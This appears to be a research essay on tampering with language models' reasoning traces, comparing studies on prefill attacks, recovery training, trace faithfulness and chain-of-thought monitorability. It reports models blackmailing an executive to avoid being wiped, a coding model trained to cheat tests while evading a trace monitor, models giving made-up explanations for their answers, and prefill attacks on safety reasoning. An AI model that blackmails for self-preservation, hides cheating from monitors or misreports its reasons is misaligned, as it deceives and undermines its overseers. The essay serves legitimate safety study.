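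The models seem to have used clues that had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful repairs as their own than failed ones. When shown a repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded, "I remember the whole thinking process." The testing software had also added tags, visible to the models but not to people reading the transcript, to messages from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence, and removing them changed its results on the chats by 24 percentage points.

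Models also rarely mention tampering unless asked. In another experiment, the researchers replaced one assistant message in each of 198 conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Every model explicitly mentioned tampering less than 1 percent of the time. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the replacement was an unrelated message about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100 percent when asked, but when told to continue, it ignored the message and carried on with the original topic. In an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues also found models' ability to notice tampering inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

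A model may notice tampering without saying so, so the risk to safety evaluations remains. It could avoid further misconduct because it returns to good behavior, or because it recognizes the prefill or the evaluation. We can infer much about how it would act after misconduct of its own only in the first case. But detection doesn't always change behavior, since Opus often flagged an edited answer and still followed it. We therefore can't use the 88 percent figure to work out how much these evaluations overstate good conduct. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track their models' ability to detect tampering, which they are better placed to do than outsiders.

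### What this does to the estimate of dependence

These findings complicate the formula for the mistake-insertion test, in which the observed change rate is about D(1 − R), with D for dependence and R for the share of mistakes corrected. A model can also return to its usual answer when there is no mistake to correct. Suppose it repairs a share c of the edits because their content is wrong, and drops a share s of the rest for other reasons, such as a foreign style or a conflict with its preferences. Then

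observed change rate ≈ D(1 − c)(1 − s).

Inserting error-free text can reduce c to zero, but it doesn't eliminate s. If D is 90 percent and s is 50 percent, the answer changes in only 45 percent of cases. A tester who assumes that error-free text can't provoke recovery would then estimate dependence at half its real value.

Edits to the reasoning are also hard to make without errors when a problem has a single right answer, because an edit that leads to 61 instead of 64 must contain a mistake. Preference questions avoid this, but Opus still returned to its usual choice in almost half of the cases with edited thinking.

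Most of that resistance came from preference, and foreign wording alone added little. Style can matter more when a model has been warned about tampering. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus about prefill attacks, its resistance to texts arguing against its preference rose by 17 to 45 points, depending on the kind of tampering. They told it to continue as normal if the text sounded like its own and to resist only text that wasn't. So R can rise because a model recognizes foreign text, even when the content has no errors. Nobody has shown how often this happens without a warning, although von Recum and colleagues found that models expressed more doubt even after a correct step was inserted.

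This matters for comparisons between models, because researchers usually have one model write the edits for all the others. A model that is better at recognizing wording it didn't write, and more inclined to act on it, would seem to depend less on its reasoning. Sampling the replacement text from the model under test would reduce this bias, but the model's own preferences would still influence the result.

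## Whether training for recovery weakens the link between reasoning and answer

A model can both recover from tampering and depend on its trace, as it does when it corrects the plus sign in writing and calculates 64 from the corrected line. Training could still strengthen one property while weakening the other. Rewarding good final answers doesn't specifically encourage a model to reach them through its written reasoning, and rewarding sensitivity to the trace may make the model easier to mislead.

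In Kim and colleagues' math experiments, training on wrong starts also made the model gain less from correct reasoning, which hints at such a trade-off. Results from experiments on harmful requests are more mixed.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often a trace and its answer differ in safety. For each harmful request, let r be 1 if the trace is safe and 0 if it isn't, and let s be the same for the answer. Then

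mismatch rate = share of outputs in which r ≠ s.

They call this the deceptive safety alignment rate, but it measures only inconsistency, not intention to deceive. It counts both safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer and unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. An output with unsafe reasoning and an unsafe answer counts as consistent.

A trace counts as safe if a language model finds at least one sentence in it that identifies the request as harmful and gives that as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. A trace without such a sentence can still count as safe if a separate classifier finds nothing harmful in it as a whole. The same classifier scores the answers. Three people checked 100 outputs, and their majority verdict on whether the trace and answer mismatched agreed with the automated one in 92 cases.

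Under these rules, a model that openly rejects an unsafe opening and then refuses counts as consistent. A silent recovery, in which the trace stays harmful but the answer is safe, counts as a mismatch.

The misleading prefill began with a fixed phrase introducing "a detailed plan", followed by 100 tokens from the 1.5B R1-Distill model. The figures below are percentages, given first without the prefill and then with it.

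| Benchmark | Model | Traces with a safety-aware sentence | Safe answers | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Gemma4-8B | 89.1 → 52.1 | 99.4 → 97.4 | 5.8 → 37.4 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.8 → 39.3 | 53.0 → 50.2 | 23.6 → 28.8 |
| | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 90.7 → 53.4 | 99.4 → 87.9 | 2.6 → 33.2 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.8 → 32.9 | 61.0 → 53.7 | 26.2 → 25.6 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 → 97.8 | 100 → 98.7 | 0.0 → 1.6 |
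| SafeChain | Gemma4-8B | 63.6 → 29.0 | 72.4 → 65.6 | 20.8 → 31.2 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.2 → 11.6 | 57.2 → 56.8 | 22.4 → 26.2 |
| | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 56.6 → 22.2 | 79.8 → 61.2 | 15.0 → 34.4 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 33.8 → 13.4 | 64.0 → 59.8 | 20.2 → 22.0 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 83.2 → 77.6 | 91.0 → 83.4 | 5.8 → 10.8 |

Gemma4-8B is the clearest example of a change in reasoning that is hard to detect from the answers alone. On StrongREJECT, the prefill lowered its answer safety by only two points but its safety-aware reasoning by 37 points.

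Zhou and colleagues write that the prefill raises the rate of mismatch between reasoning and answer for every model, but in their figures the rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on StrongREJECT fell slightly, from 26.2 to 25.6 percent. The model's reasoning and answers both became less safe, so more of its outputs were probably unsafe in both. A low mismatch rate is therefore a good sign only if the answers are also safe.

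The mismatch rates would be inflated if the judges had read the prefill as part of the trace, because it is unsafe by design. Zhou and colleagues don't address this directly, but they define the trace as what the model generates, and their printed example shows the prefill separately from the "generated reasoning". Their figures also suggest that the judges didn't read it. With the prefill, 59.8 percent of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's answers on SafeChain were safe and the mismatch was 22.0 percent, so at least 37.8 percent of its traces were judged safe. Only 13.4 percent of traces contained a safety-aware sentence, so the other safe traces were judged harmless without one. That would be surprising if the classifier had read an opening that promises a detailed plan. Even if the judges did read the prefill, that couldn't explain the drop in safety-aware sentences, because adding unsafe text doesn't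 remove a safety-aware sentence that comes later.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training that rewards only final answers. They compared models' internal activations for harmful and harmless requests just before the reasoning and just before the answer. In a two-dimensional summary of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's activations, the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one grew from 8 before the reasoning to 59 before the answer. The researchers skipped the trace to reach the answer stage, so the model could separate the two kinds of request without writing any reasoning. This suggests that a model can produce a safe answer directly from the request.

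The explanation is incomplete, though. In gpt-oss-20b the distance grew just as sharply, from 15 to 64, but that model had almost no mismatch. DeepSeek trained three of the five models to imitate R1's output, so rewards for final answers could have shaped those models only indirectly.

### What practice at recovery does to the mismatch

Zhou and colleagues also trained two models with RECAP, which trains recovery by rewarding safe final answers after misleading prefills, and then repeated the training without the prefills for comparison. The runs were small, with 2,000 prompts and four continuations per prompt. The figures are percentages on StrongREJECT with a misleading prefill.

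| Training | Qwen3-8B: safe answers | Qwen3-8B: mismatch | Qwen-14B: safe answers | Qwen-14B: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 33.2 | 53.7 | 25.6 |
| Answer reward, no prefills | 99.8 | 35.5 | 92.7 | 34.5 |
| Answer reward with prefills (RECAP) | 99.4 | 29.1 | 99.0 | 19.5 |

In this experiment, rewarding answers without prefills made the answers safer but widened the mismatch between reasoning and answer. Adding practice at recovery reduced the mismatch below its starting level in both models. This may be because a model that starts from unsafe reasoning reaches a safe answer more reliably if it first writes out why it should change course. Peng and colleagues' finding that RECAP models reconsider their reasoning more often is consistent with this explanation.

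The remaining mismatch is large. Nearly all the answers after RECAP were safe, so nearly every mismatch was a safe answer after unsafe reasoning. About 29 percent of the smaller model's outputs and about 19 percent of the larger model's were therefore silent recoveries.

Training for recovery also made safety-aware sentences less common in traces that nobody had tampered with. On ordinary SafeChain requests, 75.2 percent of the smaller model's traces contained such a sentence after training without prefills, compared with 71.0 percent after training with them. For the larger model, the figures were 81.6 and 75.8 percent. The answers stayed about equally safe, so the models had become a little less likely to write down why they refused.

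### Rewarding the reasoning as well

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), which keeps RECAP's prefills but scores the trace too. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ · R_trace · R_aware + ½ · R_answer.

A safety model supplies R_trace and R_answer, each between 0 and 1. The remaining term, R_aware, depends on how early the first safety-aware sentence appears in the trace. It equals 1 − k/N if k of the trace's N sentences come before that sentence, and 0 if the trace has no safety-aware sentence.

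Suppose a trace has 20 sentences, the first safety-aware sentence is the sixth, R_trace is 0.8, and the answer is fully safe. The reward is ½ × 0.8 × 0.75 + ½ = 0.8. If the model had recovered silently, it could have earned at most 0.5. For harmless requests, SARA rewards only helpful answers.

Each cell below gives the percentage of traces with a safety-aware sentence, then of safe answers, then of mismatches.

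| Test | Model | RECAP | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, misleading prefill | Qwen3-8B | 57.8 / 99.4 / 29.1 | 75.1 / 97.4 / 14.7 |
| | Qwen-14B | 70.9 / 99.0 / 19.5 | 77.0 / 95.9 / 15.3 |
| SafeChain, no prefill | Qwen3-8B | 71.0 / 98.8 / 3.7 | 72.8 / 95.4 / 3.6 |
| | Qwen-14B | 75.8 / 96.6 / 4.2 | 80.4 / 95.0 / 5.4 |

SARA halved the smaller model's mismatch under attack and reduced the larger model's by about a fifth, but it also lowered answer safety by two to three points. Without a prefill, SARA hardly changed the mismatch. The smaller model also answered 91 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 67 percent under RECAP. Against H-CoT, an attack aimed at a model's safety reasoning, only 50 to 56 percent of answers were safe under either method, up from 16 percent before training.

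The language model that looked for safety-aware sentences during training also scored the results, which could have biased the scores in SARA's favor. When two other language models scored the results, SARA's lead on the prefilled requests was about the same, at 15 and 18 points for the smaller model. On the ordinary SafeChain requests, one of the two gave RECAP a slightly higher score than SARA.

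In a further run on the smaller model, the researchers rewarded only the safety of the whole trace and ignored the answer. The share of safe answers under attack still rose from 87.9 to 99.4 percent, as high as when they rewarded answers alone. This is encouraging for efforts to make answers safe by improving the reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the answers depend on the reasoning text. The same parameters produce both, so training one may change the other directly.

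### The objection to grading traces

A model rewarded for its trace may learn to write whatever scores well. SARA seems open to this, because a single suitable sentence raises the reward, and raises it most when it comes first. A model could learn to open every refusal with the same remark about harm, whatever led it to refuse. Its traces would then agree with its answers but reveal little about why it gave them.

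In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its trace. In the version they studied, 86.3 percent of the programs passed those tests without solving the problem, and the monitor caught 1.4 percent of these. They chose that version because it concealed so much, so the figures show how severe the problem can be but don't measure how often it occurs.

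Under SARA, an unsafe answer loses reward however good the trace looks, whereas the coding model could get more reward by cheating and hiding it. But the trace matters most when a model misbehaves, and Zhou and colleagues don't report what the traces looked like when H-CoT succeeded.

Large developers try to avoid this kind of reward. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI, describe the company's commitment not to apply direct optimization pressure to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. They judged that models' ability to shape their traces on request was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but warned that optimization pressure could still make the traces less informative.

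OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally broken its own rule, because some of the models that scored training runs could see the traces. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI that this did no serious damage. A standard measure of how informative the traces were had stayed about constant, and access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the scores. Redwood noted that this evidence could miss a rare but important change, for example if a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of the affected runs and then learned to stop mentioning them. Redwood also reported that Anthropic had accidentally exposed traces in 8 percent of the training episodes for three of its models.

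These incidents don't settle whether SARA weakens the link between reasoning and answer. OpenAI's enormous runs applied weak pressure, while SARA bases half the reward on the trace in a very short run. We can't tell from either result what a strong reward would do in a long run.

Leaving the trace ungraded doesn't fully protect it either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several threats, including that the same model writes both the trace and the rewarded answer. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its trace.

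### Making the trace informative without a grader

Anwar and colleagues offer a way around the objection. Their training samples several traces and outputs for the same prompt and rewards a trace if it makes its own output more likely than the other traces do. For trace zᵢ and output oᵢ, in a group of n, the reward is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where x is the prompt and |oᵢ| is the length of the output. No grader reads the trace, so the model has no particular grader to please.

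In an example with two traces, a short refusal and no length term, the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, if the refusal has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other. If the probability is 0.9 after both, the reward is zero. This suggests a tension with security, because a model that gives the same refusal whatever its trace contains is very robust but gets no reward. Real outputs are longer, so there can still be some reward if the trace helps predict how the model words its refusal.

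The training did not make models less safe overall. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave fewer unsafe answers on two of three safety benchmarks and about as many on the third. A monitor that read partial traces also predicted more accurately whether the answer would be safe, and its balanced accuracy on HarmBench rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent.

But on the safety benchmarks, training made answers more consistent with the reasoning without making them more dependent on it. When Anwar and colleagues cut the traces short, the effect on the outcome was no larger than before training, though fewer traces contained a plan to comply that the answer then didn't carry out. Both consistency and measured influence increased on the coding task and on a task about disclosing product defects. So a falling mismatch rate, including the one that SARA achieved, can't by itself show that the answer depends more on the reasoning.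 Anwar and colleagues did not test whether their models recover from tampered traces.

### Training answers to depend on the trace

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, start from the measurement side. LIFT (Likelihood-Based Intervention Faithfulness Training) teaches a model to let its reasoning steps affect its answer. It replaces one step in a trace with an irrelevant fact, reworded to match the original style, and has the model write the rest again. If a is the original answer, q the question, r the original trace and r′ the new one, the score is

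score = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′).

In the problem about the 5, LIFT might replace the equation with "143 − 61 = 82". If the probability of answering 64 then drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the model ignores or corrects the new equation, the probability stays near 0.9 and the score is near zero.

LIFT then fine-tunes the model on the continuations that score between 0.5 and 8. Swaroop and colleagues explain that continuations below this range "typically ignore the intervened step or self-correct" and that those above it are usually incoherent. For the two Qwen models, they also sampled the continuations with much more randomness than usual, partly so that the models would explore new directions instead of recovering the original answer.

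The table compares LIFT with versions of the same models fine-tuned on final answers alone. The truncation score is the drop in log-probability from removing a step and everything after it.

| Model | Benchmark | Score after an edit | Truncation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K (school math) | 1.16 → 1.71 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50% → 41% |
| | SVAMP (word problems) | 1.04 → 2.01 | 2.91 → 4.55 | 70% → 69% |
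| | StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.21 → 0.64 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.58 → 1.33 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90% → 87% |
| | SVAMP | 0.54 → 0.98 | 1.93 → 3.95 | 97% → 95% |
| | StrategyQA | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 0.59 → 1.12 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90% → 90% |
| | SVAMP | 0.47 → 0.91 | 1.54 → 3.16 | 93% → 93% |
| | StrategyQA | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.48 | 87% → 86% |

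For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, an average edit made the original answer 1.8 times less likely in the comparison model and 3.8 times less likely after LIFT. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, although Mistral's nine-point drop on GSM8K is larger than their margins of error. The comparison may also exaggerate the gains, because the comparison model was fine-tuned on answers alone, which could have taught it to rely less on its reasoning.

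LIFT selects against recovery. In the earlier formula D(1 − R), the edit score can rise because the model depends more on its trace or because it corrects fewer bad steps, and the training examples favor both. The truncation score helps separate these causes, since a shortened trace contains no false step to correct. That score rose in every case, so dependence probably increased. On GSM8K and StrategyQA, however, the edit score grew by a larger factor than the truncation score, as expected if recovery had also declined. This comparison is rough because the two scores need not grow at the same rate.

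One of the printed examples shows why a defender might worry about LIFT. The question says that happy hardcore is energetic dance music and that funerals are somber and don't usually involve dancing, then asks whether playing the music at a funeral would be unusual. Before LIFT, replacing any of Qwen3-4B's reasoning steps with an irrelevant fact made no difference to its answer. After LIFT, the same kind of edit made the correct answer about 20 times less likely, even though the question still contained everything needed to answer it. Swaroop and colleagues regard this as greater faithfulness, but it could also help an attacker who can edit the trace. Swaroop and colleagues did not test any attacks, and they report accuracy only on untampered traces.

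To preserve accuracy, LIFT's training data appends the correct answer to the continuations that the edit damaged most. Some examples may therefore show the pattern of a silent recovery, in which the reasoning leads away from the right answer but the right answer follows. When Swaroop and colleagues removed this part of the training, Qwen3-8B's edit score on GSM8K rose from 1.33 to 3.14 and its accuracy fell from 87 to 39 percent.

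A more recent method has a reward that explicitly conflicts with security. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds to the prompt an intervention that favors a particular outcome. The model gets 4 points if its answer matches that outcome and its trace openly cites the intervention as a reason, loses 2 points if only one of these is true, and gets 0 if neither is. A model that ignores a misleading suggestion gets a lower score than one that follows it and says so.

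### One model on both kinds of test

Studies on both sides have tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. In Zhou and colleagues' test on StrongREJECT, 98.7 percent of its answers stayed safe under a misleading prefill. Han and colleagues classed only 32.1 percent of its outputs on RFEval as faithful. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was less resistant but more faithful, with 50.2 percent safe answers and 58.5 percent faithful outputs on the same tests. These results suggest that resistance to tampering may come at the expense of faithfulness, but they don't establish it.

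Two models are too few to establish that training for recovery weakens the link between reasoning and answer, and the tests measure different things. The safety test requires a model to recognize a harmful request and refuse it, which developers specifically train models to do. RFEval uses ordinary problems, and gpt-oss-20b's score there ranged from 13.6 percent on logic to 59.1 percent on law. The model's safety results also vary, and 83.4 percent of its answers on SafeChain were safe under a prefill.

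Differences in scoring may explain much of the contrast. A model that fully returns to its usual position fails under RFEval's printed formula but succeeds completely in the safety test. Most of gpt-oss-20b's inconsistencies on RFEval also occur right after the inserted passage. Zhou and colleagues would not detect a break there, because they appear to judge only the text after the passage. The same tendency to drop a bad opening and start again could therefore produce both the high safety score and the low RFEval score.

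A fairer comparison would test one model on the same problems before and after recovery training, and measure resistance and dependence separately. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Swaroop and colleagues did this.

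## Tests that edit the trace without provoking correction

To measure dependence separately from resistance, a tester has to change the trace without giving the model anything to correct. The tester can try letting the model write the alternative text itself, inserting text that the question doesn't contradict, stopping the model from writing any more reasoning, or taking a trace written under one prompt and continuing it under another.

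### Resampling from the same point

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) stopped a trace just before a sentence and had the model continue it many times. They then compared the outcomes when the model wrote that sentence with those when it wrote something different. In their main test, an AI email assistant learns that its company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

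The method resembles a randomized experiment. Everything before the chosen point is identical and the random choice of tokens determines the next sentence, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from that sentence and what follows it. The model also wrote every word itself, so there is no foreign style to notice and no planted error to fix. But the randomization applies to whole sentences. If a sentence both expresses doubt and mentions the board of directors, the comparison can't separate their effects.

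Let S be the original sentence and T the one the model writes in its place. The importance of S is

importance(S) = D[p(outcome | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(outcome | S)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)),

summed over the six types of response a. With only two outcomes, if the model blackmails Kyle 60 percent of the time after S and 30 percent of the time after a different sentence, the importance is about 0.18. If the rates are equal, it is zero.

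When a sentence is removed, the model may return to its idea a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore measure an idea's resilience, the number of times they have to remove it before it stops returning. They resample, find the sentence in the new continuation that best matches the original, and resample again from there if the match is close enough. A second importance score uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

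Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their importance on the second score was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, that would be like the blackmail rate moving from 50 percent to between 52 and 54 percent. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail scored higher on this score, whereas the first score had shown little difference between types of sentence.

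The second score loses part of the protection that randomization provides, because whether an idea returns can depend on what the model does in the continuation. A continuation that has abandoned blackmail is unlikely to contain a plan for it, so planning sentences may score highly partly because blackmail requires a plan. This problem would tend to inflate scores, so it doesn't explain the low ones for self-preservation. But the scores only measure sentences, and a model could act on a motive to preserve itself without writing a sentence about survival, because the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, along with an instruction to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and say it isn't definitive.

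Resampling also can't test a sentence that the model never writes. A model that reliably solves the problem about the 5 may write 9N − 12 in all 100 continuations, which leaves no cases with a plus sign to compare. Even a sentence the model writes 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 100 draws. We therefore learn little from resampling about what an attacker could achieve with text the model would not have written. Resampling also takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations.

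### Resampled sentences compared with inserted ones

Macar and colleagues used the same approach to check whether ordinary insertions understate the influence of a trace. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model's other traces. For the resampled version, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the insertion point and chose one with the intended meaning.

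Such a sentence can have no effect on what a language model writes next, or the model can acknowledge it and carry on, or change plan. The table gives the percentage of cases with no effect and with a change of plan, judged from the 128 characters on either side of the insertion.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Math: no effect | Math: change of plan |
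|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail traces, the models ignored about a quarter of the handwritten and borrowed sentences but only 11.4 percent of the resampled ones. Changes of plan were almost equally common in both groups, but the handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed the blackmail rate, while some resampled ones eliminated blackmail.

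One reason may be that a model can make a local change of plan without turning away from blackmail. After the handwritten line "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and considered exposing the affair instead, which counted as a change of plan.

The sentences from the model's own other traces did no better than those from different models, so authorship can't explain the result. Fit with the surrounding text probably matters more. A handwritten "I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere in a trace, whereas "However, that's speculative" addresses the preceding idea. Resampled sentences may work better partly because they make a more relevant point. The models also may not have recognized the other sentences as tampering, since Napa and colleagues found that models are poor at detecting changes to their traces.

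In the math tests, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, so resampling may not be the better method everywhere. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

### Reasons that the question cannot refute

In the problem about the 5, the model can find the wrong sign by rereading the question. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions whose answers can't be checked this way. One asks for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Models almost always include Einstein, but nothing in the question requires them to.

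Hao and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind and inserted into the model's thinking either a plausible or an extreme reason for leaving out the expected item. For Einstein, the plausible reason is that pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name, and the extreme reason is that he is a human and "I hate human". Each model answered every question 100 times in each condition. The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing and counted its answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as its own. All figures are percentages.

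| Model | Item included: no insertion | Item included: plausible reason | Item included: extreme reason | Disclosed: plausible reason | Disclosed: extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 70.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 1.0 |

Most of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from nearly all edits on math problems they could solve. Here, inserted text removed an item from more than half of the lists, although nearly every list included that item without the edit. The studies used different models, so the type of question may not account for the whole difference. Models also sometimes resist an edit even when the question has no right answer. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in a quarter to nearly half of its lists, and in the prefill awareness experiments Claude Opus 4.5 often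 returned to its preferred hobby.

These results show that text in the trace can control the answer. They are weaker evidence that the answer normally depends on the model's reasoning, because the inserted text is mostly an instruction to avoid Einstein, followed by a reason. Qwen3-235B complied about as often whether the reason was good or bad, and DeepSeek-R1 complied more often with the absurd reason, which also repeats the instruction in capitals. Models get extensive training in following instructions, and that ability may have little to do with whether they calculate 64 from the equation they have written.

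A small case study with DeepSeek-R1 points the same way. Hao and colleagues put an instruction to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list of important presidents in the user's message, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the thinking. Lincoln disappeared in all three cases, though the model attributed the instruction to the user when it was in the user's message and called it "my own decision" when it was in the thinking. If the same instruction works anywhere in the context, its success inside the trace isn't evidence of a special link between reasoning and answer. A stricter test would insert the criticism of Einstein without the instruction and see whether the model still dropped him.

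The explanations are a separate problem, because models often made up a reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. One answer that disclosed the instruction referred to the private thinking section, so at least in that case the model could still read that section.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, the same as the number of lists with an insertion. If they asked about every list, many questions wrongly assumed that the item was missing. Counting only lists without the item could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons from 35 to as much as 63 percent. Its rate for extreme reasons would still be about 7 percent. An overseer who read the trace would see the reason in any case, but a user who relied on the model's explanation would usually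 be misled.

### Leaving no room for a written correction

Another approach prevents the model from writing corrections, either by making it answer immediately or by keeping its original later steps in place. Both methods are meant to measure a step's direct effect on the answer. The truncation score used to evaluate LIFT also relies on an immediate answer.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* turns this into a score for each step. The researchers measure how much altering the step changes the probability of the model's usual answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If y is that answer, then

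necessity = p(y | earlier steps intact, step intact) − p(y | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = p(y | earlier steps altered, step intact) − p(y | earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = ½(|necessity| + |sufficiency|).

The second comparison deals with redundancy. Suppose a trace contains the correct equation for the problem about the 5, followed by 8N = 512. Changing 512 to 515 might lower the probability of answering 64 only from 0.9 to 0.8, because the model can still work from the equation. If the equation is also altered, the probability might be 0.7 with 512 in the line and 0.1 with 515. The score averages the two drops, ½(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.35, whereas altering only the line would give an effect of 0.1.

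The researchers call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps met that definition, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

The word "decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. The model answers immediately after the step, so the score leaves out anything the step would have led it to write next. A line such as "let N be the original number" may contribute nothing to an immediate answer and still make the next equation possible. The pruning result likewise shows that the model can do without those lines once the others exist, but it might not have written the others without them. Even when it answers immediately, the model can also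 silently correct an error by disregarding a wrong number as it computes the answer.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts traces short, as Lanham and colleagues did, to find the point at which the model settles on its final answer without adding false text. It includes only traces in which the reasoning clearly helped, so a model that could answer from the question alone doesn't count as having settled early. This selection makes the timing easier to interpret, but it means the results can't show how often models reason without needing to.

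If the tester keeps the later steps, the altered step contradicts them, so the model may copy the old conclusion or, as in the addition experiments, pay less attention to the altered number. In the problem about the 5, the tester could remove the contradiction by changing the later lines to 8N = 488 and N = 61. But a model that then answers 61 may only be copying the conclusion, so the test no longer measures the effect of the equation.

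Redundancy is still a problem when a test deletes or rewords a step instead of making it wrong. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares removing a step, rewording it, replacing it with filler, and replacing its internal activations with an average from other traces. The results of all four methods were highly correlated, and none usefully distinguished between kinds of step. The researchers therefore worked with groups of steps, which makes it harder for the model to get the missing information from a neighboring line.

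### Moving a trace to a question without the hint

Macar and colleagues' other design changes the question that precedes the trace. They gave the 14B R1-Distill model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model give the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after each sentence in turn, placed the text before the cut after the same question without the hint, and generated 100 continuations.

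If X is the hinted answer, the influence of the first i sentences is

p(X | question, first i sentences) − p(X | question).

The hint is no longer there to affect the answer directly, so any increase in the probability of the hinted answer must come from the transplanted text. The model wrote that text itself, and it contains no deliberate error. The probability usually rose gradually over the trace, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The model didn't immediately reject the reasoning when the hint was gone. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices. For example, hinted traces contained "Wait" 30 percent less often.

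Any trace ending in B will probably make B more likely, with or without a hint. The researchers selected traces that had reached the hinted answer, so part of the rise may come from the model settling on an answer as it normally does. A fair comparison would also transplant traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) acknowledge this gap in their own version of the test. They used the same model and 40 traces that didn't mention the misleading text. Half came from questions with a false medical claim, and half from questions with a bare assertion that a certain option was correct. They cut each trace every four sentences and resampled 30 times. In the typical trace, the wrong answer became at least 50 percent likely 35 percent of the way through after a false claim,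 and 72 percent of the way through after a bare assertion. False evidence may shape the reasoning early, while an assertion acts near the end. But without matched traces from clean questions, the later rise could also reflect a model committing to its answer at the usual time.

The design works best on traces that don't mention the hint, because a reference to the professor would make no sense once the hint is removed. In the medical experiments, the three models left the misleading text unmentioned in only 2 to 19 percent of traces. The transplant also can't detect influence that bypasses the trace, since removing the hint also removes any direct effect it has on the answer.

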